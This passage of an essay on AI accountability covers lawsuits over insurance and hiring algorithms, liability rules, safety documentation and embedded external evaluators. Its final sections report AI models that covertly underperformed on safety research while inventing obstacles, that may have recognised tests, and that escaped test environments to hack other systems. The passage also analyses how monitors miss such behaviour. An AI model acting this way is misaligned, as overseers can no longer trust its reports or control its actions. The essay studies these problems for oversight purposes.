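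Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed because the court could resolve them by reviewing those documents (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed several other claims because federal law overrode them. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that UnitedHealth let software do what it had promised people would do, but not that the software's estimate was wrong. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

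The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) gave the plaintiffs much of what they needed for this argument. UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how much money the company expected to save. It also had to hand over performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended care, and name the people who had helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients.

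But the court refused to order disclosure of the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. Records of how managers treated their staff may be more useful. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If a jury accepts this, it can conclude that the estimates determined how long stays lasted, without knowing how the tool calculated them.

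The plaintiffs must also prove a loss. One of their theories, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), is that customers overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised human review. Proving this wouldn't require deciding which of thousands of refusals were medically wrong.

In September, however, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) added a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had opposed the addition as too late. They cited a Minnesota case in which the doctrine didn't apply because the company had not told the regulator about the disputed practice.

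Nobody has yet received compensation through the case. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, relies on statistics instead of a contract. He alleges that Workday's applicant recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an agent for the employers that used its software. He doesn't claim it was his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes.

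In 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, a group that may include millions of people. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, she identified the central issue as whether the system has a disparate impact on them, meaning that it disadvantages them disproportionately, intentionally or not. She considered that issue "susceptible to common proof", so the applicants can try to prove it together.

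To do so, they need records showing that the system recommended older applicants less often than comparable younger ones, but they don't need to know how it ranked anybody. A defendant in an American age discrimination case can then answer that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but it has to prove this. That would be difficult for a company that didn't know which factors its model had used, so here too opacity may eventually hurt the defendant more than the claimant.

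The applicants will have to do their own statistical analysis, because in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Workday could presumably read those results, so the obstacle here is secrecy rather than the scale of the model.

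The age claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed in March 2026. In June she let claims under California law go ahead because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from California, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that in July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, and Mobley hasn't yet had to prove discrimination.

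### Whether companies pay enough to be deterred

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If it expects to pay for only a share *s* of the harm, it saves money by taking a precaution only when

*B* < *s* × *P* × *L*

The UnitedHealth complaint suggests how small *s* can be. According to Potter, it alleges that about 90% of appeals against refusals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 successes. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 90%, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But suppose that half were wrong and that each wrong one saved the insurer $10,000. The insurer would have kept $50 million that it owed, then paid back $180,000, or 0.36%, with nothing added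 as a penalty.

Appeals seem to be more common across the industry. Potter reports that private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those refusals, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. With 12% of refusals appealed and 80% of appeals successful, the hypothetical insurer would pay back $9.6 million, still less than a fifth of what it owed.

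Lawsuits on behalf of large groups can raise the share that companies pay, so the pending decision on whether the UnitedHealth plaintiffs can represent other customers is important. The EU directive also makes later claims easier by letting a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If courts apply this to software, one successful claim could help everyone who uses the same version, since all copies of it are identical.

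People still have to realise that a model may have harmed them. The woman with the pump knows that she broke her hip, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her. If she does find out, a lawyer is still unlikely to take her case over one lost interview. Strict liability wouldn't solve this problem, even if it covered the applicant's loss.

### Companies that can't pay or would rather not know

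Small companies can cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a developer with assets of 2 million euros sells a model that has a 1% chance of causing 100 million euros' worth of injuries. A precaution costing 50,000 euros would remove the risk, preventing an expected loss of 1 million euros. But the developer can lose at most its 2 million, so its own expected loss is only 20,000 euros, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

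The directive lets countries use compensation schemes when a liable company is insolvent, preferably without public funding. Such a scheme would pay victims, but it would deter carelessness only if riskier companies contributed more. Insurance could also deter carelessness, since an insurer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to demand good tests and charge more when a company has none. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new rules into premiums and adding requirements for manufacturers. But the directive doesn't require manufacturers to have insurance.

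It also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its costs from a small software company. The pump's manufacturer might then pay for a defect that the model's developer could have fixed. Injured people can still sue the developer, but they have little reason to if the manufacturer has already paid. But the manufacturer has a stronger reason to test the model before buying it.

Liability may even discourage companies from learning about defects. As with New York's hiring audits, a bad test result can become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies can also involve their lawyers in testing, as Workday did. The presumption of a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence discourages companies from hiding results, but a company can't disclose the results of a test it never ran. Laws that require testing and records, such as parts of the EU's AI Act, can partly offset this weakness. If a company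 ignores a safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, the court will presume its product was defective.

Deterrence is therefore more plausible for visible injuries caused by solvent companies than for the decisions about credit, jobs and benefits that opaque models make most often. The new directive has not yet applied to any product, so it is too early to measure its effects.

### When an explanation moves the blame to the user

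Companies might also use explanations to avoid responsibility. In 2022 the computer scientist Gabriel Lima and colleagues argued that explanations can make patients and others affected by a model appear to have control over it, and that designers could use those people as scapegoats. UnitedHealth has already pleaded that the plaintiffs' own negligence, or the acts of third parties, contributed to any injuries, although such defences are often routine.

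Suppose the insulin pump had displayed "Dose increased because you entered a large meal" and asked the woman to confirm, and she had pressed the button half asleep. The manufacturer might argue that she saw the reason for the dose and accepted it. Under the directive, a court can reduce or refuse her compensation if she was partly at fault. If a nurse had pressed the button, the manufacturer would still owe her the full amount, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce its liability to her.

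The recitals give her some protection. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer should expect some users to lose concentration. The explanation may also have been unfaithful. If the model had raised the dose mainly because of a faulty sensor reading, the message would have led her to check her meal instead of the sensor, and the message would be better evidence against the manufacturer than against her. Even if the message was accurate, a court should ask whether she could have known the dose was too high, and what she could have done about it in the middle of the night.

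## Whether documents and resident evaluators can vouch for the largest models

A court can decide who pays for a broken hip after the accident, but governments and customers want to know in advance whether the largest AI models are safe. They mostly depend on documents that the models' developers write. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Documents and evaluators can both provide good evidence of how a model was built and how it behaved in tests, but they provide much weaker evidence of how it will behave in untested situations.

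### What developers write down

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers publish a short document with each model. A model card lists who built the model, what they meant it for, which data they tested it on and how accurate it was for different groups of people. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and sex. These show that the model often labelled older men as smiling when they weren't. A buyer can act on this without understanding the network, but the card doesn't explain why the model makes the mistake.

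A model card describes the finished model. Raji, Smart and colleagues wanted companies to keep records throughout development, and in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) they set out an internal audit with five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and who might be harmed.
2. Mapping: they find out who is building the system and list the ways it could fail.
3. Collecting documents: they check that the model card, a description of the data and other records exist.
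4. Testing: they try to make the system fail and rate how likely and how serious each failure is.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and write a plan to fix the problems.

This method deals with what Cobbe and colleagues called unwitting opacity, because someone has to record a decision when the company makes it. Internal auditors can also see things that outsiders can't. But they work for the company they are auditing, a conflict that Raji and colleagues acknowledge. The method also doesn't oblige the company to publish the auditors' findings.

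The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law. Providers of high-risk systems must document the design, the training data, the tests, the known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also state what they designed the system to optimise. That entry would have shown that the health care algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must record how they trained and tested the model, its number of parameters, and the computing power and energy they used. They give most of this to regulators on request and publish only a summary of the training data.

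Legislators have found it easier to pass such duties than to bring them into force. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring impact assessments for such systems, then delayed its start date before anyone had to comply.

### Sorting the statements in a safety report

Developers of the largest models now publish much longer documents, often called system cards or safety reports. The developers' statements need different kinds of evidence. Google's staff made the following three statements about Gemini 4 Argon in the safety report discussed earlier and in Dragan and Popa's post about it.

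| Statement | Kind of statement | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it | Measured behaviour | Run the tests again, and vary them |
| Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning | Process followed | Read the training records and the code that calculates penalties |
| In a small separate run, an accidental penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less | Claim about why | Repeat the run without the penalty |

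Google's comparison run gave the company good evidence for the third statement without anyone reading the parameters. Experiments like this are practical for small runs, but a developer can't train its largest model twice to find out which of many decisions produced a particular behavior.

The statement about sabotage is hard to interpret. A model may behave well in a test because it would never sabotage monitoring or because it recognised the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently sometimes did. A reader of a safety report usually can't tell which explanation is right.

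Developers also combine measurements into an argument that a model is safe, and the argument can be weak even if every measurement is correct. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, reviewed the argument and found the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use gave it other reasons to do so.

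Readers of the public report could have spotted some of these weaknesses themselves, but METR had seen more evidence. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on evidence from a previous review, including five passages cut from the public version of the document, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### How much companies and governments disclose

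The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on the information they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers had changed some of the questions, so a harder test may explain part of the drop. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, but IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do.

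A high score doesn't mean people understand the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index, awards OpenAI a point for disclosing the name of the program that collects web pages for training and how website owners can block it. This helps website owners, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will do.

Governments also leave gaps when they describe their own systems. Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined every entry and found that about 24% didn't specify what data the system used. Many entries promised speed or efficiency without mentioning that the system could make mistakes, and few explained how staff learned to interpret its output.

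The Canada Border Services Agency, for example, has a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry barely describes what officers do with a flag. A traveller who gets stopped can't find out whether the officer had to act on the flag. Chinook, a widely criticised tool for processing visa and permit applications, doesn't appear in the register under that name. Das and colleagues also cite a study of 303 automated government tools that found published impact assessments for only 4% of them.

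The study calls the result "visibility without contestability." It covered only the register's contents, so it can't show whether the officers' training is bad or just undocumented. But the size of the models can't excuse these omissions, because an agency can explain what its officers do with a flag even if nobody can explain why the tool raised it.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks may arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo gives the example of an incident that arose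 much earlier in development than the final tests and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It would therefore show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

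Dmytro Syzov (2026), of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is limited because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners away.

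OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with a narrower task. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR is examining misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

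| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools, and whatever staff share with them | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
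| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What they can say about removals | Whether they think each one was justified | How removals affect their conclusions | Whether removals affected their conclusions |

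Two of OpenAI's restrictions could matter a good deal. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The public therefore won't learn what Transluce finds while a model is used only internally, which is when Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

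OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says it doesn't have this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise.

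Apollo's right to complain in public is an improvement on earlier audits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work essential. Without such a right, readers may not be able to tell what the auditor didn't see, as is often the case with New York's hiring audits. Transluce has also agreed to publish every request for further access and whether OpenAI approved it.

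Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which removes one reason for an evaluator to be lenient. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides what more they may see. Transluce hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it.

### What METR found and what it could publish

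On 5 November METR published the first detailed results of its work at Anthropic, where it had tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. If models improve faster, the company has less time to notice problems in one model before using it to help build the next.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

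The main evidence was an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure.

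None of these estimates required explaining a model's output. METR measured the models' progress from outside and used the company's records to work out what had caused it, much as Obermeyer's team did with the health care algorithm. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October.

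Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that the evidence might help other developers go faster. This is a better reason than a lender's wish to protect its formula, since faster progress elsewhere is part of what METR was worried about. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could interpret the evidence independently, without anyone having to publish it.

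METR published more freely earlier in the year, when it knew less. It had spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave METR access to its best internal models and their written reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Deeper access may bring evidence that is more useful but harder to publish.

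The visit did show that a company's public account can leave out something important. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

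The public statement may well have been true, but it suggested a comfortable margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private version would have had little basis for saying so.

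### What the European Commission can demand

METR and Apollo are inside these companies by invitation, but the European Commission doesn't need one to examine a model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it demand a general-purpose model's documentation and evaluate the model, either directly or through experts it appoints. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it.

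It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. A provider with sales of 40 billion euros could owe 1.2 billion euros. By comparison, an employer that ignored New York's hiring law for a year would risk about half a million dollars.

The Commission has not yet used these powers in a formal case against Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies have disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

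The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, neither the Commission nor the invited evaluators would have both the access and the authority of a bank examiner. The Commission's powers would be strongest over released models, while the evaluators can study unreleased ones but can't compel anybody to answer.

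### Predicting what a model will do next

The hardest job for any substitute for transparency is predicting how a model will behave in new situations. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on its GPT-6 Astra model, provides a useful test. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. They gave it matched programming tasks, describing the work as safety research in one version and as research into making models more capable in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

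Comparing matched tasks is the same method as sending an employer two applications that differ only in the name. It works on a model that nobody can read, and it isn't very expensive. A tester would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, if the items were independent. But somebody had to suspect that the description mattered before they could test for it.

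OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. This isn't surprising, because the model failed at most of the items under either description, and deliberate poor work can look like an honest failure. A supervisor reading one transcript would have had little evidence of it. The pattern, as is often the case with discrimination, showed up only when results under the two descriptions were compared.

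The finding also affects how much anyone can conclude from a clean record. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models haven't attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. If the models had made 20 attempts and the monitors had a one-in-ten chance of catching each, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the monitors had recorded none. The value of a clean record therefore depends on whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable, which Apollo is also assessing.

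OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but it learned that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the task, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases, such as when researchers asked for help teaching models to evade monitors.

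Without knowing the cause, it is hard to predict where else the problem will occur. A hospital might ask the model to help with research on animals, or a government might ask it to analyse weapons. The model may have doubts about either task, and those doubts may or may not make its work worse. OpenAI could test both, but testing 50 kinds of sensitive work, each under two descriptions with 490 items per description, would take 49,000 items, and the tester would still have to think of the right 50. If researchers knew which activity inside the model linked its doubts to the quality of its work, they could look for that activity in tasks nobody had listed. The text-translation tools discussed earlier are a start, but they are not yet dependable.

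Until then, a developer can keep comparing matched tasks after release, limit the model to tested kinds of work, and have people check the results where covert poor work would do the most damage. Evaluators inside the company can help. METR's assignment at OpenAI includes looking for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning. METR may well discover another pattern like this one, but it is less likely to find this one's cause, since OpenAI's own staff had the parameters and training records and couldn't identify it.
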